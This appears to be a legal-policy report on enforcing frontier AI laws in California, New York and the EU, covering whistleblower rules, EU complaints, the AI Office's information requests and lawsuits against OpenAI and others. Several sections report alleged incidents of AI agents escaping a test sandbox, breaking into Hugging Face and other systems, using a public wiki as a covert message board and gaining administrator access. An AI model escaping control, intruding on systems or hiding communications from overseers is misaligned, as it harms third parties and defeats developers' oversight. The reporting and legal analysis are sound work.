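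Private suits also fit the frontier duties less well than they fit biometric privacy. A person whose face a company scanned knows it happened. It is hard to say who is harmed when a framework omits a required section, and outsiders can't see the incident reports. A private right of action would mostly help people enforce the duties that cover public documents, which are the easiest for an attorney general to check. It could do more after an accident, when plaintiffs could demand internal test results, though disclosing some of them would be dangerous.

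Politics probably mattered as much as these arguments. Industry groups usually oppose private lawsuits more strongly than any other part of a bill, and California had already made the same compromise in its 2018 privacy law, which lets consumers sue only over certain data breaches.

### Employees who report dangers

SB 53 makes one exception, which lets an employee sue a frontier developer that retaliates against them for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but it doesn't have to turn out to be right.

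This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but an accountant who notices that the company never paid for a promised outside test probably doesn't.

Under the Act, a court can order temporary relief, such as keeping the employee in their job while the case continues, and can award lawyers' fees to an employee who wins. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons.

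SB 53 sets no amount of compensation. A dismissed employee can claim lost wages and compensation for distress under California's general law on wrongful termination. The state's older whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports lawbreaking and adds a penalty of up to $10,000, which the employee keeps. Whistleblowers get no share of a penalty that the attorney general wins, so they have little financial reason to come forward.

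A retaliation case is still the closest a private person can come to testing compliance with SB 53 itself. To decide whether an employee had reasonable cause to believe that the company had ignored its framework, a judge would have to look at what the company promised in the framework and what it did.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, so New York employees have to use the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law. The omission is less serious than it looks because section 740 covers former employees and many contractors as well as current staff, and courts can order reinstatement, back pay and, for wilful retaliation, punitive damages.

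### Complaints to EU authorities

Anyone in the EU can complain about a breach of the AI Act, but the route depends on who is complaining.

| Who complains | Where | What the complainant gets |
|---|---|---|
| A company that builds on the model (a "downstream provider") | The Commission, under Article 89 | A hearing before the Commission closes any proceedings that resulted from the complaint |
| Any person or organisation | A national market surveillance authority, under Article 85 | The authority must take the complaint into account |
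| Someone with inside knowledge from work | The AI Office's whistleblower channel | Confidentiality and protection from retaliation |

A downstream provider that complains must identify the model's provider, describe the facts, name the provisions at issue and explain why it suspects an infringement. It may add information it has gathered, such as test results. Downstream providers have useful evidence because they see how a model behaves in real products, but they depend on the model's provider and may not want to antagonise it.

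Members of the public have a weaker route for complaints about GPAI models, because complaints under Article 85 go to national authorities, which cannot enforce the GPAI duties. Members of the public can write to the AI Office directly, but the AI Act gives them no formal status if they do.

The AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act, so member states must ban retaliation and provide remedies for it. That protection works through national law and may not help an engineer in San Francisco. SB 53 might not help either, because its list of protected recipients does not include foreign regulators. An American employee who wants to report a breach to the AI Office should probably also report it to California's attorney general.

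None of these complainants can compel the Commission to test a model, open proceedings or impose a fine. The AI Act also does not entitle them to a reasoned decision that they can challenge in court if the Commission rejects their complaint, as EU competition law does for formal complainants. They can go to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration, but the Ombudsman's recommendations do not bind the Commission.

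### Suing in a European court

The AI Act gives nobody a right to damages. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that a company caused their harm if the company had breached the AI Act. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claimants have to rely on more general laws.

The most promising route for consumer groups is the Representative Actions Directive of 2020, which lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers over breaches of listed EU laws. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to that list. An organisation can ask a national court for an injunction without proving that anyone suffered a loss or that the company was negligent. It would still have to show that the breach harms or may harm consumers' collective interests, which is easier when a model gives users dangerous advice than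 when a technical file is missing.

Compensation is harder to obtain, because the Representative Actions Directive supplies only a procedure. The right to money must come from elsewhere, usually national law. German law, for example, allows damages for the breach of a statute that is meant to protect individuals. It is debatable whether Article 55 is such a statute, because systemic risk concerns society as a whole. However, the Court of Justice took a generous view in a 2023 case against Mercedes-Benz, holding that EU rules on vehicle emissions also protected individual buyers.

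Competitors may have a claim too. In *Muñoz*, a 2002 case about grapes, the Court of Justice held that a trader must be able to sue a rival that ignores EU quality standards. A developer that pays for thorough testing could argue that the same principle lets it sue a rival that skips such testing.

A provider would have a serious defence to any of these claims. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the GPAI duties, so a national court might decide that it cannot rule on them before the Commission has. The claimants would reply that Article 110 added the whole AI Act to the list, with no exception for GPAI models. The Court of Justice will probably have to settle the point.

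The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more useful to people who have already been harmed. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. If a claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage they suffered, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

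A breach of Article 55 might trigger that presumption, but a provider would argue that a duty to assess risks governs the company's conduct and is not a safety requirement for the product. The directive also compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, psychological harm and damage to private property or data. A business that lost money because a model failed would have to sue under its contract or national law.

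### The suit of 12 November 2026

On 12 November, four American nonprofit advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026).

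The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves in repeated cycles
- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
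- deploying models that may slip out of their developers' control

They also argue that these practices are a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or the use of property, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains.

The groups want two injunctions, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on the day of the complaint. The other would stop them from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. Under the wording of the first, a company could still release a cheaper model that was no more capable than its best, though some news reports describe this injunction as a ban on all new models.

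The case is at an early stage. No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) mentioned no ruling five days later. There appears to have been no ruling by early December either. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so the lack of responses is little indication of how they will defend themselves.

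### How the suit gets around SB 53

The UCL bans any "unlawful" business practice, and California courts let private plaintiffs base a UCL claim on a violation of another law, even one that gives them no right to sue. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court allowed a private group to bring a UCL claim against a grocery chain for selling cigarettes to minors, although private parties couldn't sue under the criminal statute it relied on. The nonprofits' theory reportedly rests on public nuisance law, so they don't need to prove that anyone violated SB 53.

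A private plaintiff could also try to base a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) on a violation of SB 53. For example, a customer who paid for a model because the developer's framework promised outside testing might claim that skipping the tests was an unlawful practice. The developer would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general. But the SB 53 provision on enforcement covers only civil penalties, which private plaintiffs can't recover under the UCL anyway. They can get an injunction and the return of money they lost to the defendant, but not damages.

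A court would probably reject another argument the companies may make, that SB 53 permits them to build powerful models as long as they publish the required documents. In *Cel-Tech* (1999), the California Supreme Court distinguished between a law that makes conduct lawful and one that merely doesn't forbid it. Only the first protects a defendant from a UCL claim, and SB 53 doesn't permit companies to create a nuisance.

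New York has no equally broad private claim. Section 349 of its General Business Law lets people sue over deceptive practices aimed at consumers, for their actual loss or $50, and a court can raise the award to $1,000 if the deception was deliberate. A customer might use it against a company that lied about safety tests, but could not use it against a company merely for filing an incident report late.

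### What the plaintiffs still have to overcome

Since 2004, a private UCL plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. They have a good precedent in a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, which let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to Aetna's policy. The companies will probably argue that a group founded to campaign on AI diverts no resources by doing so. That objection is weaker against Public Citizen, which campaigns on many other subjects.

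Proving a nuisance will be harder, because most of the feared harm has not happened yet. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers doubted anyone could sue before a disaster. The plaintiffs therefore begin with harm that has already happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped OpenAI's controls in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. Other alleged incidents include unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to Philadelphia police.

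The complaint also quotes the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Such statements could help show the companies knew of the danger. In 2017 a California appeal court held former lead-paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted their paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. But lead paint was already poisoning children. A judge could accept that the July hacking was a nuisance and still decide that it doesn't justify banning models no one has built.

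The requested injunction may be the weakest part of the case. California judges can decline a UCL claim that would make them decide complex economic policy or do a regulator's job, and this one would require both. The court would also have to define "more capable". A new model might be better at mathematics, worse at hacking and safer overall, and the company would need to know before training whether the injunction allowed it. A narrower injunction, such as a ban on testing hacking skills on computers connected to the internet, would be easier to define and to justify with past events.

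### Suits after harm

People who have already suffered harm can sue without relying on the UCL. Tech Policy Press' *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) describes families who sued OpenAI over suicides, with claims including negligence, defective products and wrongful death. Private plaintiffs continue to file cases, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) examines five from around mid-October 2026. Plaintiffs who win such claims can receive damages, which neither frontier statute offers.

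A breach of SB 53 could strengthen such a claim. California courts can presume negligence if a defendant violated a law designed to prevent the kind of injury the plaintiff suffered. One family suing OpenAI argues similarly that the company's conduct amounted to manslaughter and was therefore negligent in itself. If a model helped someone carry out an attack after its developer had skipped a promised test, the victims could use the broken promise as evidence. They would still have to prove that the test would have revealed the danger, and the developer would probably hold most of the evidence.

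## What have the enforcers done so far?

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have paid a fine or penalty under any of the three frontier AI laws. The European Commission had sent formal questions to dozens of companies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI, but the title page of his complaint cites much older laws, not SB 53. New York's two offices were still preparing for the RAISE Act to take effect.

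Much of this activity followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

### The AI Office's first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. That date comes from Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers. It is consistent with a statement by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, who said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (26 August) that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) also quotes a written statement by Virkkunen. It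 dates from 1 September but probably describes the same requests.

The Commission has not named the recipients. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, put the number at more than 30, in the US, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's account is more precise. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, while a group of unknown size, including some developers of "the most advanced" models, received questions about safety and security. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know:

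- how companies protect their models and the physical infrastructure behind them, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. These are probably the safety questions that Virkkunen described, since only those providers have a cybersecurity duty.

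The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data using the official form or had ignored informal enquiries, so the questions appear to be a final reminder to the least cooperative providers.

The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, the Commission cannot fine a company for ignoring a simple request. It must first demand the information in a formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar sequence for these letters, where a company that ignores one request gets another and risks a fine only if it ignores that too. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, so the Commission seems to have chosen the gentler procedure.

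### Did OpenAI and Anthropic receive one?

At first the Commission suggested that the companies it knew best had mostly not received requests. Virkkunen said some providers did not get one because the AI Office had been in close contact with them for months. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said much the same. The Commission would not say at the time whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request.

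In mid-October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both received requests from the EU AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, links the requests to the Hugging Face incident and to an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had apparently found the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily insufficient.

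I think OpenAI and Anthropic were probably among the original recipients and the Commission kept this quiet. When Virkkunen described the requests in October, she listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, which closely matches the August questions. The AI Office may instead have written to the two companies in September or October, after informal talks disappointed it.

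Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models that attacked Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. The Commission would have a stronger case over a model already on the EU market. OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, whose safety chapter covers risks during development, but a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's scope.

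### A threat of recall, but no order

On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order" and bring their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, but thinks a recall is unlikely.

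By then the Commission also had an incident report to examine. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had reported the incident. Regnier refused to say when the report had arrived. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the technology news site The Next Web reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the public confirmation. If the incident was serious enough to fall under Article 55 and the report was late, the Commission could fine OpenAI for the delay alone.

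ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has come closest to an official test of a model. By 10 September it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and there is no sign that its tests were part of an evaluation under Article 92, the AI Act's procedure for testing models.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any Article 92 evaluation, order or fine by early December. An evaluation could be under way without public notice, and four months is short compared with the 19 months the Temu case took.

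The AI Office has been setting up ways to gather evidence. Mätzler reports that the office launched a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

### Who does the work in Brussels?

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said only about 35 people worked on enforcement.

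The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if it fills them all, the two teams and the new staff would total 110 people. The policy group Pour Demain, in a report cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people to supervise GPAI providers by 2030.

More than 30 companies are answering questions, and the compliance team has roughly one person for each. A good answer about copyright may take a few hours to check, but an answer about how a company contains its most capable agents could occupy several specialists for weeks. Touzet wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The August requests were not concentrated on those providers, though the copyright questions may have taken little effort to send.

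### Why OpenAI did not have to report the hack to California

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but KQED reports that the law did not require the company to tell the state. Most kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any. The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and KQED takes this exclusion to cover what OpenAI was doing.

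Bonta could challenge that reading. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well the models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company, so he could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover an escape during the test. But he would also have to show deception that materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act, according to a Euractiv headline. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, whether or not anyone is hurt. California defines a reportable incident more narrowly, so it had no clear right to a report about the year's best-known incident, even though it has more frontier developers than any other state.

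In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, the company wrote in a post that the law should require developers to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

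Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company called AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would find them harder to afford, but he accepted that the protections might be necessary. Their value to the public would depend on the details, since officials would learn nothing from a duty to monitor unless the company also had to report what it found.

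California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also prepared an informational hearing on frontier AI and cybersecurity in August, and its background paper cites the Hugging Face incident.

### From investigation to lawsuit

A coalition of states demanded answers from OpenAI, and in early September California attorney general Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the company over the Hugging Face hack. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. He was also watching whether the wider industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that does not include SB 53.

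Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. Four days earlier, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups had sued five AI companies in the same San Francisco court.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of its role only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint puts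 the number of agents at about 700.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deception, alleging that it failed to follow its own internal policies while telling customers and the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. This claim may be easier to prove than the one about dangerous testing, because it mostly requires comparing the company's statements with its records.

According to the complaint, the Hugging Face attack was one of many incidents. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly. In one case, agents allegedly obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The incidents may differ greatly in seriousness, and a company could have good reasons to withhold the details of some, but outsiders cannot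 judge either point without a fuller list.

OpenAI allegedly refused to give Bonta that list. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

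Pusateri's first point is fair, since other companies' models have also broken into outside systems. But it would be a weak defence in court, because a company usually cannot excuse a misleading statement by showing that its competitors had similar problems.

### Two older laws and what they allow

The complaint's title page cites the UCL and section 3494 of California's Civil Code, which lets public officials act to end a public nuisance.

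To show a fraudulent practice under the UCL, Bonta needs to prove only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. He could also use a breach of SB 53 as the basis for an "unlawful" practice. That would still be a UCL claim, so the title page would not necessarily mention SB 53. The complaint's introduction, which summarises the case, does not mention SB 53 either, but refers to misleading statements, inadequate safeguards and danger to the public.

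| | UCL and public nuisance | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | $1 million per violation |
| Orders to change conduct | Yes | None for these breaches |
| Return of money to those who lost it | Yes | No |
| Surrender of profits | Yes, in a suit by the attorney general | No |
| Factors in setting a penalty | Seriousness, number of violations, persistence, duration, wilfulness and the defendant's wealth | Severity |

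Bonta has sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the business it controls. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation and penalised both defendants, the combined maximum would be $400,000. If it counted each of the 700 agents instead, the combined maximum would be $3.5 million. If it counted every customer who read a misleading safety claim, and there were a million of them, the theoretical maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

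California courts have found very large numbers of violations in misleading marketing cases. In 2022 an appeal court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the UCL and a related law on false advertising. The penalty was $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations, many of them individual brochures and other communications. Bonta would need similar evidence of how many people OpenAI's safety claims reached.

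He would also struggle to show how much profit OpenAI made from the alleged violations. The company could argue that a test before release earns nothing. He might reply that OpenAI saved money by not building a secure test environment and gained time over its rivals, but both benefits would be hard to quantify.

The orders could matter more than the money. An injunction might require OpenAI to keep test agents off the internet, monitor them continuously and report escapes to the state. Such requirements would be close to the standards of adequate practice that SB 53 lacks, but they would bind only OpenAI.

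Public nuisance is the less certain of the two claims. Bonta must show that OpenAI interfered with a right shared by the public, and the company will probably answer that its agents harmed particular organisations, which can sue for themselves. Xinhua reports that the intruders accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face and that, according to the platform, they affected no other customer-facing models or datasets. Bonta tries to meet this objection in the complaint. He lists other targets, including foreign government databases with health information, and argues that anything connected to the internet could be at risk.

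If the nuisance claim succeeds, ending the nuisance could cost more than the UCL penalties. A court first ordered the companies that lost California's lead-paint case to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the paint, and they settled for $305 million in 2019.

### Why not SB 53?

Bonta explained the lawsuit in his newsletter, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" and "disregarded red flags" (quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). He has apparently not said why he chose these laws, so the reasons that follow are inferences.

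Most obviously, SB 53 provides only for monetary penalties. An attorney general who thinks a company's testing endangers the public will want a court to order the company to change the testing, and a $1 million penalty would not change it.

SB 53 is also hard to apply to the facts. It has no general rule against careless testing, and if KQED is right that OpenAI did not have to report the attack, Bonta cannot bring a claim for failing to report it. The ban on misleading statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with a developer's framework, so OpenAI could argue that a general assurance about secure test environments is about neither. The UCL does not require Bonta to tie each statement to a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

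The remaining ground is failure to follow a frontier AI framework. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke "its own internal policies", but an internal policy counts under SB 53 only if it is part of the framework. Bonta would have to find a specific promise in the framework and prove that OpenAI broke it. He may not have had enough evidence by November, if OpenAI gave him as little as he says.

Bonta still has that option, because neither law rules out the other's remedies. If documents that OpenAI hands over during the case reveal a broken promise, he could ask to amend his complaint or bring a separate claim for up to $1 million per violation.

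### The earlier complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. The allegation followed OpenAI's release of a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

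OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety rules. At that level, the framework requires special safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

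OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the safety report published with the model had clarified it.

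Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This second criticism is better, because a framework hardly restricts a developer that can settle its meaning in the same report in which it announces a new model.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No lawsuit or penalty over the allegation appears to have followed. Bonta's staff may have investigated and found OpenAI's reading reasonable, or they may never have investigated at all.

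Either way, California missed a useful test case. The main documents were public, nobody had been hurt, and a court could have decided whether an ambiguous promise counts against the company that wrote it. OpenAI could not have used SB 53's good-faith exemption to excuse a failure to follow its framework, because the exemption covers only statements. Five months later, the attorney general faced a much larger incident without any ruling on what a framework requires.

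### What OpenAI promised in 2025

Bonta had another source of influence over OpenAI that he does not have over its rivals. California supervises charities that hold assets in the state, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it reorganised its business in October 2025, Bonta agreed not to object in return for a set of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records them. On safety, the main ones are:

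- The directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in matters of safety and security.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board has an effective right of approval over the business's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the board of the business but can attend its meetings.
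- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

Senior managers must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in this agreement and a parallel one with Delaware. It thinks the most important is the rule that directors consider only the mission.

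In some ways these commitments go further than SB 53. The safety committee has authority over the development of models as well as their deployment, including the kind of internal testing that went wrong in July. It can also stop a release, which no California official can do under SB 53. But the committee consists of OpenAI's own directors, and the agreement does not require it to use its powers.

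Disputes under the agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court, where Bonta has now sued, but the agreement sets no penalties. The title page of his complaint does not cite it, though some of his allegations describe conduct that might breach it. If OpenAI's directors put growth ahead of safety in a decision about testing, they may have broken the rule about considering only the mission. If the company withheld information about lost control of its agents, it may have broken its promise to keep the attorney general's office informed. Bonta would need evidence of what the directors knew and decided, since a company-wide culture of haste does not prove that the board breached its duty.

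### Brussels and Sacramento compared

The Commission could not formally question anyone until 2 August, more than a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Soares quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, as complaining at the end of July that Europe's response had been "silence". Bonta had all his ordinary powers from the first day, but he announced his formal investigation after the Commission had sent its first requests.

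Bonta then moved faster than the Commission in public. He sued 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, while the Commission, as far as outsiders can tell, was still reading answers. But he still has to prove his case to a judge, and the trial could be years away, whereas the Commission can act by its own decision once it has investigated.

The EU can fine a company just for withholding requested information, but SB 53 has no equivalent. If a company resists an investigative subpoena in California, the attorney general can ask a court to order compliance, or sue on the evidence he has and demand documents as a party to the case. Bonta chose to sue OpenAI, which had allegedly refused to cooperate.

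EU regulators have questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, according to Euronews, and dozens of other companies about copyright. Bonta has sued only OpenAI, although he says he is monitoring the whole industry. Focusing on one company makes sense for an office that must prove every allegation in court, but it gives some support to Pusateri's complaint.

The public has learned more from California than from the EU. The figure of more than 80 incidents became known because Bonta included it in a public complaint. OpenAI may have told the AI Office as much or more, but the Commission has published neither its questions nor the answers. Companies may speak more freely in private, and the AI Office may be able to secure safer testing without a public dispute. But customers and independent researchers have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

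## Could politics or the courts stop enforcement?

No court order, federal statute or Justice Department lawsuit appears to have blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. But the Trump administration opposes most state regulation of AI, members of Congress have proposed a national law that would replace the states' frontier rules, and a federal appeals court is considering how much information California can make AI companies publish. The European Commission instead faces the threat of US trade retaliation for fines on American companies.

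### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also preempt state law by saying so in a statute, or by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law. A federal agency's regulations can preempt state law too, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject.

An executive order cannot by itself stop enforcement of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because it is a presidential instruction to the federal government. Congress has passed no law on frontier model safety, so the two state laws have little federal law to conflict with.

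### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It directs agencies to use their existing powers. Baker Botts' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* describes four methods: identifying "onerous" state AI laws, challenging them in court, restricting funds for states that keep them, and working towards federal preemption.

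State disclosure laws are an obvious target of the order. It tells the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and it asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones. The commission regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, so a state could argue that Congress never gave the commission power over AI developers.

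The order also calls for a draft law that would preempt state AI rules except in a few areas. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* lists the exceptions as child safety, AI infrastructure, state governments' own use of AI, and other topics to be decided later. Frontier safety is not on the list, though the last category could include it.

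The funding threat applies to broadband grants, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A state that loses a grant can still enforce its law, so the threat puts pressure on states but does not preempt their laws.

### What the Justice Department has done

The Justice Department has supported xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against two states, including Colorado. xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law would force it to change its chatbot, Grok, to reflect the state's views (Insurance Journal, *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over State's New AI Law*, 2026). The department joined the challenge (Faegre Drinker, *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments*, 2026). Colorado had repealed the law by July, but the administration's proposal against state AI laws,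 published that month, still used it as an example (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal judge refused to suspend that law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed. A month later, gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk's xAI Blocks Minnesota's Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported that the company had blocked the law. If that is right, a higher court probably intervened.

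Both laws restrict what an AI system may produce or do for its users. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead mostly require companies to publish documents and follow their own rules, so the administration's complaint that states force models to give biased answers fits them poorly. The department could still sue over compelled disclosure or interstate commerce.

### Where Congress stands

Congress has repeatedly declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Another attempt to block them failed that November, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

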